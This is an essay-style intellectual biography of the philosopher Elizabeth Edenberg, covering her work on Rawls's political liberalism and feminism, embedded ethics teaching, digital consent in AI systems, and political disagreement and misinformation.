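# Elizabeth Edenberg: from political philosophy to the ethics of AI

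## Training in political philosophy, to 2016

Elizabeth Edenberg is an assistant professor of philosophy at Baruch College, part of the City University of New York. Her fields are political philosophy, the ethics of technology and political epistemology, which is the study of knowledge, truth and disagreement in political life. Much of her recent work concerns misinformation, consent to the use of personal data and injustice in algorithmic systems. She wrote her doctorate on the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), and this work draws on his theory.

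### Education and first posts

According to her Baruch College profile, Edenberg has a BA in philosophy from American University, where she joined the honour society Phi Beta Kappa in 2006, and a PhD in philosophy from Vanderbilt University. Vanderbilt awarded her a graduate fellowship in 2009. Her dissertation, *Political Liberalism and Its Feminist Potential*, is dated July 2015. The feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman chaired the committee, and the other members were Larry May, Robert Talisse and Leif Wenar.

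She also collaborated with two of the four. With Friedman she wrote an article on consent, discussed below. With May, who works on the ethics of war, she produced the volume *Jus Post Bellum and Transitional Justice* (2013), two years after she organised a workshop of the same name at Vanderbilt. *Jus post bellum*, Latin for "justice after war", covers what former enemies owe one another once the fighting stops. Transitional justice is the related question of how a society coming out of war or dictatorship should deal with the wrongs of the old order.

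By 2016 she was at Fordham University in New York. According to the Baruch profile, which gives no rank for her there, she designed a brochure called "Why Study Philosophy", served on a support network for LGBT people and their allies, and presented a paper, "Growing Up Sexist", to Fordham's workshop in social and political philosophy that April.

One of Edenberg's early publications is a medical study. *Patient Understanding of Benefits, Risks, and Alternatives to Screening Colonoscopy* (Schwartz, Edenberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a telephone survey of 98 people in Indianapolis who were about to have their first screening colonoscopy. The paper lists her affiliations as Indiana University's Department of Medicine, its Center for Bioethics, and Vanderbilt's philosophy department. A research programme at the bioethics centre funded the survey. The interviews ran from November 2008 to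 September 2009, and her earliest dated role at Vanderbilt began in August 2009, so she probably joined the study through the Indiana centre, before her doctorate or just as it began.

The interviewers asked patients to describe, in their own words, what a colonoscopy was for, what could go wrong and what other tests they could have had. About 91% could state the purpose, but only 48% could name any risk, and 24.5% could name an approved alternative. Three of 98 patients could give what the researchers counted as the minimum for informed consent: the benefit, the two major risks (a tear in the colon and bleeding) and one alternative. Of those with some education beyond high school, 74% could name a risk, compared with 22% of the rest.

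Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged the limits of a small convenience sample from one city, and some patients may have forgotten what a doctor once told them. Their point about timing still holds. Patients who learn more usually do so on the day of the procedure, after they have taken time off work, arranged a ride home and gone through the unpleasant preparation, when backing out is hardest. Edenberg's later work on digital consent deals with a similar gap between agreeing and understanding.

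### Rawls's political liberalism

Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, starts from the fact that people who are free to think and worship as they like come to hold different views about religion, morality and the good life, and that further argument does not bring them to agreement. In an article on schooling for the journal *On Education*, Edenberg (2018) says that Rawls's treatment of this fact inspired her own approach to the hostility of political debate.

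Reasonable disagreement is the kind that persists among decent people who reason responsibly. Suppose the board of a public school must decide whether every class should begin the day with a prayer. One mother is in favour because she believes that God requires it. A second family follows another religion, and a third has none. All of them have thought about the matter honestly, and they would still disagree after a long discussion. Rawls explained such cases by what he called the burdens of judgment, which lead conscientious people to weigh the same evidence differently, so that they can reach different conclusions that are equally reasonable.

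If the board makes the prayer compulsory, it uses public power on children whose families reject the belief behind the rule. That raises a question of political legitimacy, which is the right of a state or rule to exercise power over people. For Rawls, power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials "all citizens may reasonably be expected to endorse". A constitution that allowed compulsory prayer would fail that test, because two of the three families could endorse it only by giving up their convictions.

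Public reason similarly limits how citizens argue, asking them to justify laws and policies by values they can share, such as freedom, equality and fairness. The mother might argue that children need a quiet minute before lessons, and the other parents can assess that claim whatever they believe about God. Her argument supports a minute's silence, though, which may not be what she wanted. Rawls asked for public reason only on constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, which include freedom of conscience but not matters like the colour of the school gates.

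Political liberalism holds that political power must be justifiable to citizens who hold different but reasonable moral and religious beliefs. Rawls contrasted it with comprehensive liberalism, the liberalism of Kant or Mill, which recommends autonomy or individuality as an ideal for most of life. A comprehensive liberal would like the mother to raise a free thinker, while a political liberal asks only that she deal fairly with the other families as fellow citizens. She can keep her "comprehensive doctrine", Rawls's term for a person's whole moral or religious outlook.

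Consent is a much older answer to the question of legitimacy. In Edenberg's first article in political philosophy, "Unequal Consenters and Political Illegitimacy" (*Journal of Political Philosophy*, 2013), she and Friedman examined what consent is worth when those who give it are unequal. In ordinary life, a worker with no savings may sign a contract that a richer one would refuse, so the poorer worker's signature is weak evidence that the terms are fair. Rawls's test avoids part of this problem because it depends on what free and equal citizens could reasonably endorse, not on what people have actually agreed to. But the test then depends heavily on what "reasonable" means.

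### Reasonable citizens and the feminist critics

Susan Moller Okin and other feminist philosophers had already objected that Rawls's political liberalism requires citizens to be "reasonable" in public political debate but disregards their nonpublic views, although many traditional practices at home undermine women's equality. Some of these critics concluded that feminists should reject the theory. In her dissertation, Edenberg set out to reclaim a revised version of it for feminist purposes, using the hard test case of children whose families bring them up on sexist doctrines. Unlike an adult, who can leave her church, a child has not chosen one, and the state that educates her must decide what it may teach her against her parents' wishes.

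Edenberg's 2016 chapter *Civic Education* sets out the central argument in detail. It begins with a dispute about whether political liberals can educate future citizens without turning them into comprehensive liberals. Amy Gutmann and Eamonn Callan thought they could not. Callan saw the problem in teaching the burdens of judgment, since a child who learns that other faiths are equally reasonable will probably hold her own differently. Others defended Rawls. Stephen Macedo and Victoria Costa argued that the justification for the lessons stays neutral between reasonable doctrines even if the effects on children do not. Gordon Davis and Blain Neufeld added that the lessons themselves differ from those of comprehensive liberals, because political liberals confine them to the basic institutions of society and public political life.

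Edenberg's diagnosis is that Rawls gave one word two jobs. He used "reasonable" to mark out which citizens and doctrines a just society must accommodate, and here he wanted a generous standard that would admit most religions, liberal or not. He also used it to decide whether people's political arguments meet the standard of legitimacy, and here he needed a strict one. When she takes the idea apart she finds three requirements:

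- respect for fellow citizens as free and equal persons, who deserve fair terms of cooperation;
- recognition of the burdens of judgment, and so of the fact that decent people will go on disagreeing;
- acceptance that political power is legitimate only if citizens use public reason on basic matters.

She argues that schools should teach the first two, which amount to a minimum of moral respect, but should not require the third, because it involves accepting a particular theory of legitimacy. A state that hopes to include a wide range of believers may not demand that of children.

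Suppose the mother at the school board regards the other parents as her equals and understands how they came by their beliefs, yet still thinks that the law should follow scripture. She is unreasonable by Rawls's full definition, but by Edenberg's she is a reasonable citizen whose argument cannot make a law legitimate. Edenberg's definition seems to describe many religious voters better, and it lets a school respect the woman's child without endorsing the mother's politics.

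One difficulty with the split is that a state that governs by public reason presumably needs a good number of citizens who believe in public reason, and if schools do not cultivate that belief, it must come from somewhere else. The feminist critics could also object that a more generous standard admits more sexist doctrines. Edenberg can answer that respect for all citizens as free and equal is a demanding test, and that a man who denies women this standing fails it. But a doctrine can grant women the vote and equal standing in court while teaching that wives should obey their husbands. In the dissertation, Edenberg claims that the revised theory serves "some crucially important feminist aims" but is not a comprehensive feminist theory.

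### "Growing Up Sexist"

The paper she took to the Fordham workshop in 2016 appeared in *Law and Philosophy* in 2018 as "Growing Up Sexist: Challenges to Rawlsian Stability". Her subject shifts from what schools may teach to whether a society of the kind Rawls described could last. For Rawls, stability required citizens not only to refrain from revolt but to support just institutions because they have a sense of justice. His wish to secure this kind of stability drove many of the changes he made between *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and *Political Liberalism*.

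According to Edenberg, a theory has to explain both how a child acquires a sense of justice and how an adult who has one stays committed to just principles while also holding a religion or philosophy of her own. Philosophers had argued at length about the adult's commitment and largely ignored the child's development. But pluralism affects both. If citizens hold different doctrines, their children grow up within them, so any account of moral development has to work in all of those homes.

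In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls explained how children acquire a sense of justice. A child with loving parents comes to trust them and follow their rules, later learns cooperation as a member of schools, teams and other associations, and finally comes to care about the principles of justice for their own sake. The first stage assumes that the family is just, but *Political Liberalism* allows for households in which sons and daughters alike take their earliest moral lessons from an unequal arrangement where women serve men. Edenberg concludes that pluralism undermines Rawls's account of moral development, that *Political Liberalism* does not explain how children acquire a sense of justice, and that the book therefore fails to deliver the robust stability Rawls sought.

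Edenberg held that Rawls, his defenders and his critics had all overlooked how reasonable pluralism affects Rawls's account of moral development. As a claim about children in general, this would be a little too strong. *Rawls's Neglected Childhood* (Brennan and Noggle, 1999) had already discussed stability together with the child's sense of justice, and found "a rather ironic sort of neglect" in Rawls's attitude to children.

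Rawlsians have a serious reply, which Christie Hartley and Lori Watson have developed furthest. In *A Feminist Defense of Political Liberalism*, they take up the complaint that liberals focus too narrowly on the state and miss the social hierarchies that form outside it. Their book *Equal citizenship and public reason* (2018) gives the boldest version of the reply, arguing that the core commitments of political liberalism rule out, as unreasonable, every conception of justice that fails to secure "genuine, substantive equality" for women and other marginalised groups. If that is right, political liberalism was never neutral about sexism. A society governed by it would need laws and public institutions that work against women's subordination, and a girl growing up in a sexist home would be treated as an equal nearly everywhere else.

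A more modest reply appeared in the journal that later published Edenberg's paper. *Political Liberalism, Ethos Justice, and Gender Equality* separates the justice of coercive law from the justice of citizens' non-coercive dealings with one another, including those within a household. A political liberal can then call an unequal marriage unjust without proposing that the state police it. This answers Okin's objection that Rawls does not apply principles of justice directly to the household. It does much less for a child raised in an unequal household, because identifying what is wrong with her moral education does not give her the one she needs.

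Hartley and Watson's reply is stronger on this point, because equal institutions outside the home could supply part of what the family withholds. How much they can supply depends partly on the empirical question of how far school and public life correct what children learn from their parents in their first years, and partly on how far a political liberal may go in trying to correct it. Okin thought that a robust civic education might counteract sexist teaching at home. But as Edenberg notes in *Civic Education*, the more robust the schooling becomes, the harder it is to distinguish from the comprehensive liberalism that Rawls had wanted to leave behind.

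## Georgetown's Ethics Lab and the work on digital consent, 2017 to 2020

By September 2017 Edenberg was working at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Baruch College lists a talk she gave that month at Delft University of Technology on the methods of Georgetown's Ethics Lab. She probably moved over the summer, since she had chaired the New York Society for Women in Philosophy until May. In November the speaker list for the Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium* (2017) listed her as a postdoctoral fellow at the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, the Georgetown institute to which the Lab belongs. Within about a year she had a more senior post, and her colleagues called her "our Senior Ethicist" in Ethics Lab's *Senior Ethicist Investigates Role of Moral Values in Political Conflict*, an item about her London fellowship in the summer of 2018. She was also an assistant research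 professor by the time she left for Baruch in 2020.

### Ethics in the programming class

The philosopher Maggie Little led the Lab, which employed both designers and philosophers. It specialised in embedded ethics, which means teaching ethics through exercises inside technical courses instead of in a separate course. The Lab's staff worked with chemists and programmers on exercises to fit the courses they already taught. Ethics Lab's *Embedded Ethics Program* lists courses as different as Environmental Chemistry and Sexual Politics in the Arab World. The work began in 2017 with Engaging Ethics, a programme funded by a gift from Chandler and Paul Tagliabue. According to Georgetown University, it reached about 350 students in 25 classes over two years.

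From autumn 2019, a grant from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, paid for similar exercises in three computer science courses: Advanced Programming, Introduction to Algorithms and Introduction to Artificial Intelligence. Edenberg was the project's senior ethicist. Little hoped that the computer scientists would eventually run the ethics sessions without the philosophers.

Edenberg led sessions in Advanced Programming with Ray Essick, who taught the course. According to Ethics Lab's *Students Reflect on Programming Concepts*, they began by having students connect the technical meaning of key programming terms with their ethical implications. The last session of that autumn was about privacy and consent. Ethics Lab's *Students Focus on Ethical Challenges in Privacy* reports that, for homework over the Thanksgiving break, students showed other people a fictional form in which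 a public-private partnership asked for a wide range of personal data, and discussed with them what they would share and in what setting.

In spring 2020 the same course took up contact-tracing apps. These apps record which phones have been near one another, so that people who were close to someone with COVID-19 can get a warning. Ethics Lab's *CS Students Explore the Ethics of Contact Tracing Apps* describes how the team asked students to think through the design of such an app as one part of a public health response. Ethics Lab's *Mozilla Responsible CS Grant* asks whether you would install the app if your school or employer required it before you could come back, and what you would want to know first. A programmer must decide whether the app stores places or only encounters, who can read the records, and when the app deletes them. People will more readily accept an app that stores little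 data, but health officials will learn less from it about where the disease is spreading.

Better design does not solve the problem that the app is required. A student can press "accept", but if she refuses, she cannot return to campus. Ethics Lab's *Complicating Consent* describes a harder version that Essick and the postdoctoral fellow Alicia Patterson ran later in 2020, after Edenberg had gone to Baruch. They compared the university with a car factory that made the same demand of its employees. A worker who refuses may lose her wages, the kind of inequality that Edenberg and Friedman had examined in "Unequal Consenters".

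According to Ethics Lab's *Strengthening Connections Between Ethics & Computer Science at Georgetown*, students in the first year liked the concrete cases and wanted more discussion, with closer links to the technical material. Essick said that the sessions improved every semester. That is decent evidence that the classes were worth attending, but course feedback cannot show whether the students went on to build different software. Mozilla renewed its support, and the Lab began to develop its approach with teachers at other universities.

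Edenberg's job also took her to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute's Tech Summit 2.0, where she sat on a panel on 4 December 2019. Her Baruch profile lists the panel as "Ethics of the Future: AI, Transhumanism and the Age of Super-Intelligence". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Little moderated the panel, and Edenberg's colleagues published an account of it titled *AI: Even If Accurate, It May Still Encode Bias*. The headline suggests that the Lab was more interested in the faults of systems already in use than in superintelligence.

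### Three problems for notice and choice

Edenberg's first paper on AI was about consent to the use of personal data. She wrote it with Meg Leta Jones and Ellen Kaufman, both from Georgetown's programme in Communication, Culture and Technology. Jones taught there and studied the law and history of digital privacy. Kaufman was a second-year master's student who worked on the ethics of intimate technologies, from dating apps to robots that act as emotional surrogates. Edenberg and Kaufman presented the paper at a symposium in Brussels in November 2017. The Future of Privacy Forum's programme for the event lists Alexandra Wood, who later became Edenberg's main collaborator on algorithmic bias, as a co-author of another talk.

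In *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018), Jones, Edenberg and Kaufman criticized notice and choice, the privacy practice of telling users how a company will use their data and asking them to accept or decline, as cookie banners do. Hardly anyone reads the notice, users usually have to accept the terms or go without the service, and withdrawing consent later is difficult. They argued that AI makes these weaknesses worse. Cameron's summary for the IEEE Computer Society, *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2018), quotes the three problems they named.

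One problem is that AI systems are unpredictable and opaque. A company cannot give notice of a use it has not foreseen, and people value these systems partly for finding connections that nobody foresaw. A woman may agree to let a shop keep a list of her purchases, but if the shop's software infers from the list that she is pregnant, it is hard to say that she agreed to that.

*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* presents a stronger form of the same worry. Some AI products change how they work after users have agreed to them, so nobody can know at the time what the agreement will cover. The article concludes that informed consent to such products is impossible on the usual view, but adds that people seem to manage informed consent under similar ignorance elsewhere. A patient cannot foresee everything a surgeon may find, but she can still reasonably agree to an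 operation, presumably because hospitals, licensing boards and courts limit what the surgeon may do next. Few app users can count on similar protections.

Jones, Edenberg and Kaufman next discuss the problem of AI in social settings, which can draw personal information out of people in unexpected and even manipulative ways. A lonely man may tell a companion robot things he would never write on a form, and no notice he accepted when he bought the robot prepares him for that conversation.

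The remaining problem is what the paper calls the "Internet of other people's things". Sensors and connected devices in homes and streets collect data about whoever is nearby. They often have no screen for showing a notice, and the people they record may have no dealings with the company behind the devices.

The obvious remedy is more automation, with software either delivering notices for the company or choosing and communicating consent for the user. The three authors accepted that either might be better than a take-it-or-leave-it form. But they wanted AI consent to work as a partnership between the parties, with responsive design and continual consent, so that permission could be revised throughout the relationship. *Automated informed consent* (2024) instead proposes that users delegate the consent process to software, rightly arguing that almost nobody can read all the policies that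 apply to them. Delegating would save people a great deal of time, but the software can only follow instructions, and users who cannot foresee what a company will do with their data will struggle to write good ones.

### The visitor and the smart speaker

Suppose a woman accepted the maker's terms when she set up her smart speaker. A friend comes to dinner and talks about his divorce. The speaker mistakes a word for its wake-up command, records half a minute of the conversation and sends it to the company. The owner agreed to recordings in her home, but she cannot consent for her friend, who never agreed to be recorded and may not have noticed the speaker.

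*Analyzing the Legal Roots and Moral Core of Digital Consent*, which Edenberg and Jones published in *New Media and Society* in 2019, examines the gap between legal and moral consent. Consent in the moral sense is a deliberate transfer of rights that one person communicates to another. When it is morally transformative, it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. It is the difference between surgery and battery, or between borrowing a car and stealing it. It holds between particular people and covers a clearly defined action. Legal consent grew out of this moral idea, but a legal system has to set thresholds, such as a signature or a ticked box. A company can meet the threshold, and a court might find that it has all the consent the law requires, even when nobody has consented in the moral sense.

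Privacy law differs a good deal between countries. Edenberg and Jones examined the origins of the different legal frameworks to see whether they rest on common moral ground. They proposed judging all of them by the "moral core" of consent, meaning the rights and interests at stake when consent is morally transformative. For the dinner guest, the test is whether he knowingly allowed this recording for this purpose. A legal system in which only the owner's contract matters does badly by that standard. One that gives rights to whoever the data describe does better, though the company may have no practical way to find the guest and ask him.

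Edenberg called her other Delft talk of September 2017 "Digital Consent: A Return to Political Philosophy", and the 2019 paper is Rawlsian in structure. Edenberg and Jones look for a standard that can apply across different legal traditions, much as Rawls looked for terms that citizens of different faiths could share. The parallel is incomplete because Rawls's citizens live under one government and have to settle on terms, while Europe and the United States can keep different privacy laws indefinitely. A shared standard matters most when data cross a border and two legal systems claim jurisdiction over the same case, and the paper addresses such international conflicts.

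Jones's later history of the web cookie, *The Character of Consent* (2024), makes a single measure look harder to apply. It follows 25 years of transnational disputes and shows that the person clicking the pop-up can be any of three legal figures. That person is a "data subject" under data protection law, which is mainly European, a "user" under communications privacy law, and a "privacy consumer" under consumer protection law. Each body of law has its own history, institutions and motives. Jones therefore describes the trouble with consent as "an identity crisis" and asks who is consenting and to what.

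The dinner guest is a data subject, because the recording is about him, but he is hardly a privacy consumer, since he bought nothing. Whether he "used" the speaker by talking near it is a legal question. One might object to Edenberg and Jones that consumer law exists mainly to prevent deception and unfair dealing, and can do this well without securing consent in the moral sense. That is a fair point about much of consumer law, but whenever a legal system treats someone's consent as the reason a company may do something to him, it is reasonable to ask whether he gave it.

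Continual consent would help the guest only if the device alerted him to its presence. The speaker could light up, announce that it had detected a new voice and ask permission. *Can You Meaningfully Consent in Eight Seconds?* (Seymour 2023) examines the ethical problems of spoken consent to voice assistants, and its title suggests how little time he might have to answer. Alternatively, the guest's phone could signal every speaker in range not to record him. Automation seems much less troubling here because the phone is refusing on his behalf. If it refuses something he would have allowed, he loses a little convenience, whereas if it accepts something he would have refused, the company treats as permitted an act that wrongs him.

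### Consent or rules

Jones and Edenberg returned to the subject in *Troubleshooting AI and Consent* (2020), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. They wrote that consent can work "moral magic" by making permissible what was not, but that it has come under strain as a way of governing data, and that AI has added to the strain. They describe five ways this has happened, set out five elements of meaningful consent, and apply them to AI systems. They conclude that meaningful consent is viable, but only "within a particular digital landscape". They also ask why some commentators have given up on individual consent, and whether it has a future in a world of smart devices.

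Several critics think that it has none, or should have none. *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019) denies that the practice of notice and consent can morally transform the relationships it claims to reshape. It finds that the practice harms consumers by burdening them with decisions they cannot meaningfully make, subordinating their basic rights to platforms' business interests, and breeding resistance to any alternative. Corren, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes a "consent burden" on people before and after they agree. Firms present consent as individual control, but in practice they gain unchecked power to regulate. On this view, legislators should decide directly what companies may do with data. For example, a rule against keeping bystanders' voices would protect the dinner guest without requiring his consent.

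Doubts about consent have spread well beyond privacy. Pozen and Levinson (2026), two American law professors, describe a crisis of consent that runs from private contracts to constitutional democracy and global governance. Jones has also become more critical of some uses of consent. In *'Teen Consent' Is Not a Solution to Social Media* (2026), an essay for *The New Atlantis*, she rejects the idea that teenagers' agreement can solve the problems of social media, an idea that in the essay's words "makes sense for nobody — except tech companies".

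Consent also has new defenders, who concede most of the criticism. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) call the moral magic of consent in current privacy law "pure illusion", because the law changes people's rights when they have not agreed to anything. They would keep consent but make it harder to obtain. Their standard of "demonstrably informed consent" would require a company to produce reliable evidence that a person understood the terms that matter. The company might use short comprehension tests like those in online ethics training, and they report preliminary experiments suggesting that this is feasible.

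Such a test would have revealed the gaps in understanding that Schwartz, Edenberg and colleagues found among colonoscopy patients. It would also make consent harder to ask for, so companies might ask less often, which would be a good thing. But a factory worker can pass a test on a contact-tracing app and still be unable to refuse the app, and a dinner guest who never sees the terms cannot be tested on them. Frischmann and Rajtmajer write that nobody before them had studied how privacy law could repair consent's moral magic. They may be right about a legal standard, but six years earlier Jones and Edenberg had asked what would make digital consent meaningful.

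*Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* warns that even if courts become stricter about online boilerplate, consumers left to navigate their choices alone may fall back into the same inequalities of power. The article also notes that reading privacy terms is dull.

Edenberg has kept a role for consent in her own account. In June 2020 she gave a talk, "Why Consent is Still Morally Relevant in the Digital Age", at the Bled Ethics Conference in Slovenia. She wrote the chapter "Consent" for *A Companion to Digital Ethics*, which Floridi and Taddeo (2025) edited, and she has spoken on "Consent and Securing Digital Rights" in Oxford, Kobe, Porto and New Haven, among other places. That title's pairing of consent with rights fits the view of consent she set out with Jones. If consent is a transfer of rights, people must have the rights before they can transfer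 them, and they need law to secure those rights against a large company. The dinner guest's permission or refusal binds the speaker's maker only if some rule already gives him a claim over recordings of his voice. Substantive rules would then come first, and consent would govern the uses that people might reasonably want to allow, such as a patient sharing her recordings with a researcher who studies speech disorders.

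## Baruch College and political disagreement, 2020 to 2026

Edenberg has taught philosophy at Baruch College since autumn 2020, and the college still listed her as an assistant professor in May 2026. She usually teaches the introductory course, Major Issues in Philosophy. She has also taught environmental ethics, business ethics and, in autumn 2023, Truth and Politics, which the college lists under both philosophy and political science.

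Edenberg had long been interested in truth in politics. In October 2013, as a graduate student, she gave a talk called "Can Truth Play a Role in Public Reason?", and her London fellowship in 2018 was for a project on the same theme. That year she also joined the steering committee of the Political Epistemology Network, an international group of scholars.

Her main collaborator in this field is Michael Hannon, a philosopher at the University of Nottingham. Their *Political Epistemology* (2021) is a collection of essays by philosophers on topics such as fake news and echo chambers. They later wrote a survey, *A Guide to Political Epistemology*, in which they trace interest in the field back to Plato but say that most of its growth has come in the past few years.

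### A quarrel on Facebook

Two neighbours, Dana and Tom, are arguing in their town's Facebook group over a plan to close the high street to cars. Dana posts an article reporting that shops earned more during a trial closure, and Tom replies with one reporting that they earned less. By the tenth comment, he has called her a snob and she has called him a dupe.

After the American election of 2016, most proposed remedies for political disagreement treated it as a failure of knowledge. Facebook and Twitter relied heavily on users to spot and challenge false claims, and schools expanded media literacy classes. Philosophers offered more elaborate diagnoses. Quassim Cassam blamed epistemic vices, personal failings that get in the way of knowledge. Regina Rini pointed out that people who share a post are not always vouching for it, and proposed that platforms track each user's reputation for accuracy.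 Michael Lynch blamed "tribal arrogance", a group's conviction that it knows better than its opponents, and recommended intellectual humility.

In *The Problem with Disagreement on Social Media*, her chapter for the collection, Edenberg (2021) accepted that these measures could help but thought they did not address the underlying problem. People can reason well and still move further apart in their views. If Dana belongs to several cycling groups whose members keep sending her sound evidence for closing streets, she ought to become more confident that streets should be closed, and the problem is that other evidence never reaches her.

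The platforms make this worse because their algorithms favour whatever holds attention, which is often divisive. Edenberg cited a May 2020 *Wall Street Journal* report on Facebook's internal research, according to which a small pool of hyperpartisan users caused a disproportionate share of the bad behaviour. She argued that Facebook could reduce division without restricting speech if it stopped promoting the posts of its most active users.

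Her central argument uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. People earn appraisal respect by doing something well, and they can lose it. Recognition respect is due to everyone simply as a person. Rini's reputation scores and Lynch's humility both depend on how people rate one another as sources of knowledge, which is a form of appraisal. In a polarised society people rate their own side highly, and a long argument tends to lower their rating of the other side, because each failure to persuade looks like proof that the opponent cannot reason. Recognition respect can survive a bad argument, so Tom can think Dana badly informed and still accept that she has the same standing in the town as he does.

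But Edenberg asks for more than this. She wants citizens to see their opponents as well motivated and their opponents' proposals as morally decent. That is a judgement of character, and getting to know someone better can overturn it, just as it can overturn a judgement of competence. Recognition respect is stable because it does not depend on such judgements, so it becomes less stable as she builds more of them into it.

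She also wants platforms to stop optimising for engagement, growth and time spent, and to start from values that most people share, such as freedom and equality. She cites studies in which polarisation fell when groups came together around what they had in common. These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to newsfeeds, and companies can measure clicks much more easily than respect. Edenberg leaves the design to a team drawn from many disciplines and walks of life. Facebook once had a team called Common Ground that proposed ways to increase empathy between opponents, but the company disbanded it.

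### Epistemic peers and civic peers

Should Dana become less sure of her view because Tom disagrees? Epistemologists usually ask this about epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence, are about equally good at assessing it, and are free of distortions such as tiredness or drink. If two peers calculate a restaurant tip and get different answers, each has reason to doubt their own. But many philosophers think peers may stay just as sure of their views when they disagree about moral or religious questions.

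In *Political Disagreement*, her other 2021 chapter, Edenberg argues that this debate applies to politics less easily than it seems to. She names four sources of political disagreement: evidence, interpretation, values and experience. Dana and Tom are not epistemic peers at first, because they have read different reports. Swapping links deals only with the evidence, and they may still interpret the same figures differently, since the trial took place in December, when shops are busy anyway. They also have different values, as Dana cares most about clean air and Tom about access. Tom drives his mother, who cannot walk far, to the chemist on the high street, and this experience has taught him things about closed roads that Dana has never needed to know.

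Dana and Tom are civic peers throughout. Edenberg defines civic peers as members of the same political community, who live under the same laws and often share political power. She prefers the term to "citizens" because it more clearly includes immigrants. An epistemologist wants to know what Dana should believe about the street and looks for a rational resolution. A political philosopher expects the disagreement to last, looks for fair ways to live with it, and asks how the town can decide legitimately when some residents will go on objecting.

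If people confuse the two questions, they can end up silencing one another. Dana gives Tom reasons she thinks are decisive. When they don't persuade him, she concludes that he was never her epistemic peer. "So much the better for my view," as Edenberg puts it. Dana could then ignore Tom's objections if only those of epistemic peers counted in politics.

In this chapter, people are civic peers because they belong to the community, and Edenberg leaves open whether a theory should add a moral threshold. By 2025 she had tied civic peerhood to respect for others as free and equal. A neighbour who posts that tenants should have no say about the high street is a civic peer by the earlier definition but perhaps not by the later one. Either way, the closure will affect him as much as anyone, and the council still has to govern him.

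### Raz's objection and epistemic abstinence

Rawls kept religious and philosophical doctrines out of public reason. He also avoided claiming that his political conception of justice was true, and called it reasonable instead. In 1990 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected to this "epistemic abstinence". He argued that "there can be no justice without truth", because anyone who recommends a theory of justice must think that it describes what is just.

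Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, defends a limited form of abstinence. She thinks that political liberals should take no position on how citizens ought to revise their own beliefs when their peers disagree. This is slightly different from the abstinence that Raz criticised. She addresses his objection only in a footnote, where she says that her defence seems mainly to answer Jean Hampton, who thought that Rawls's abstinence weakened his defence of rights.

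Other philosophers had tried to fill that gap. R. J. Leland and Han van Wietmarschen asked reasonable citizens to accept that even the most competent thinkers disagree about doctrines like their own. Van Wietmarschen later warned that if disagreement among peers weakens the justification for a belief, as it does with the restaurant bill, a believer who accepts that her peers disagree may no longer be justified in her faith.

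Fabienne Peter began from the opposite view, that peers who disagree may reasonably keep their beliefs. She argued that people often cannot recall or share all the evidence behind their convictions, so they should be cautious about the authority they claim for them. David Enoch doubted that any such account could work. He argued that whatever convinces a believer that her faith cannot justify laws to others is likely to weaken her faith too, and if she still believes it is true, she seems to lose her reason for not using it to justify laws.

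Edenberg replies that political liberalism does not have to choose between these theories. A citizen may lose confidence when peers disagree, stand firm, or never think about it, as long as she accepts public reason. She may find grounds for accepting it in her own religion, and political liberalism itself provides a moral reason. Rawls compared public reason to a criminal trial, in which the court excludes evidence from an illegal search, even if it is accurate, because the defendant has rights. Similarly, a voter can be certain of her faith and still owe her neighbours a justification they could share.

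In 1995 Leif Wenar, who later sat on Edenberg's dissertation committee, objected that accepting the burdens of judgment commits citizens to a controversial view about knowledge. Many religions teach that anyone with an open heart can see the truth, so their members will not accept that people who reason well may miss it. Edenberg reads the burdens as an open-ended list of likely causes of disagreement, which a reasonable citizen need not endorse as a theory. This reading asks less of believers than *Civic Education* did, where she wanted schools to teach students, among other things, to recognize the burdens.

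Her argument is a fair answer to Hampton, since it rests on citizens' rights, but it is an incomplete answer to Raz. She notes that Rawls kept only the truth of whole doctrines out of public justification and left room for other truths. But her case depends on the claim that citizens owe one another respect as free and equal, and Raz could ask whether that claim is true. She could say yes without committing herself to any religion or theory of peer disagreement, but she would be going further than Rawls, who wanted "reasonable" to replace "true" as the standard for political principles.

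The practical side of the article is easier to accept. If voters could discount anyone they judged ill informed, the poor and badly schooled would probably be among the first to lose their say, although they often know most about the policies that affect them. Edenberg writes that her students who have lacked enough food or stable housing know far more about social support than she or most elected officials do. This is hard to reconcile with her advice to remain agnostic about what fellow citizens are able to know, because a council has to judge who understands hunger before it can consult them. The advice makes more sense if it means that everyone is entitled to a hearing and the council weighs the quality of their information afterwards.

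### Misinformation and trust

Edenberg is now applying these ideas to misinformation (false or misleading claims) and disinformation (such claims spread in order to deceive). Baruch College lists her chapter "Misinformation, Disinformation, and Political Liberalism" as in progress for an Oxford handbook on Rawls edited by Hartley, Watson and Blain Neufeld. She has given related talks in Manchester, Bergen, New Orleans and Orange Beach, Alabama. The Manchester talk was called "Responding to Misinformation by Building Trust: A Rawlsian Argument". She has also spoken about manipulation, persuasion and deception by AI at a Paris meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

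Respect for disagreement may leave falsehoods unchallenged. A week before the council votes on the high street, Tom shares an invented report that an ambulance got stuck at the barrier and a patient died. If Dana treats this as another reasonable difference of opinion, the false report may decide the vote.

Edenberg does not ask her to do so. In the social media chapter, Edenberg says that fighting false and manipulative claims is important, and she expects bad actors to keep exploiting politics. Dana can respect Tom as a person and still tell him that the story is false. Edenberg argues that he is more likely to listen if Dana has not just called him a dupe. Rawls's definition of reasonable disagreement also excluded disputes that arise from prejudice, narrow self-interest or errors of logic.

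This works well enough for neighbours who will meet again. It is much weaker against the person who invented the ambulance story, who may live abroad and has no interest in fair cooperation. Hannon raises another difficulty in his own chapter of the collection, where he compares much political talk to cheering for a team. If Tom shared the story only to cheer for his side, he may not much care whether it is true.

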